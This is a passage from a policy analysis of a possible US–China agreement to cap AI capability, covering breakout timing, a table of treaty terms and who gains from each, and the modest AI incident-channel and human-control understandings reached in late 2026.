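The leading state could probably break out faster. Suppose its unpublished methods kept it six months of progress ahead. Under the human-level ceiling, it would have to make 2.5 years of progress instead of three, which would take 15 months at twice the 2026 pace. The follower would then have no time to spare if the leader cheated, while the leader would have three months to spare if the follower cheated. Fast detection therefore matters most to the follower, although the leader may demand more proof of compliance before it gives up a race it expects to win.

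The table gives the likely effect of each term. The last column is a judgement that assumes the leader has the larger economy and more of the advanced chips, as the United States does now.

| Term | Part of the security cost it reduces | Who benefits more |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Losses from undetected cheating | The follower, since the leader could break out sooner and has more secrets to lose |
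| A lower ceiling | The chance that a response comes too late | The follower, since the leader gives up more of its prospects |
| Secure second-strike forces | Losses after a successful breakout | The follower, which has more reason to fear domination |
| Permitted defensive AI | Damage from cyberattacks, disease and false alarms | The leader, unless it shares its better systems |
| Economic penalties | The temptation to cheat | The leader, which can withhold chips and trade |
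| The right to sabotage | Response time | The follower at first, though either side could use it |
| Signals of restraint | The rival's fear, and so the risk of a preventive attack | Both, though the leader has to give up more |

Negotiators can combine terms to make the bargain more even. For example, the follower might accept severe economic penalties in return for inspections that cover the leader's most advanced laboratories. An American government would probably ask for something in exchange for giving up the country's technological lead, a loss that Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

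### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China had adopted none of these terms by early December 2026. Their most concrete results came from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The official Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

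The American record closely matches this, except in its wording. The White House fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is only the administration's name for AI, so the title does not mean that the two countries were negotiating over superintelligence.

Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Shared assessment methods could eventually help inspectors enforce a ceiling based on abilities. The incident channel would help less. It could speed up the response to an accident that one side chose to report, but a government secretly building superintelligence would be very unlikely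 to use it to disclose the project. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. They are voluntary, have no means of verification or enforcement, and would not restrain either country's AI development.

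Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions", so it is unclear whether the understanding covers a single drone strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports only that Xi said the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

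Even a detailed agreement on human control of nuclear weapons would not put a ceiling on AI capability. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both went on building more capable AI. A commander could comply with that understanding by approving every strike that a superintelligence planned. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI.
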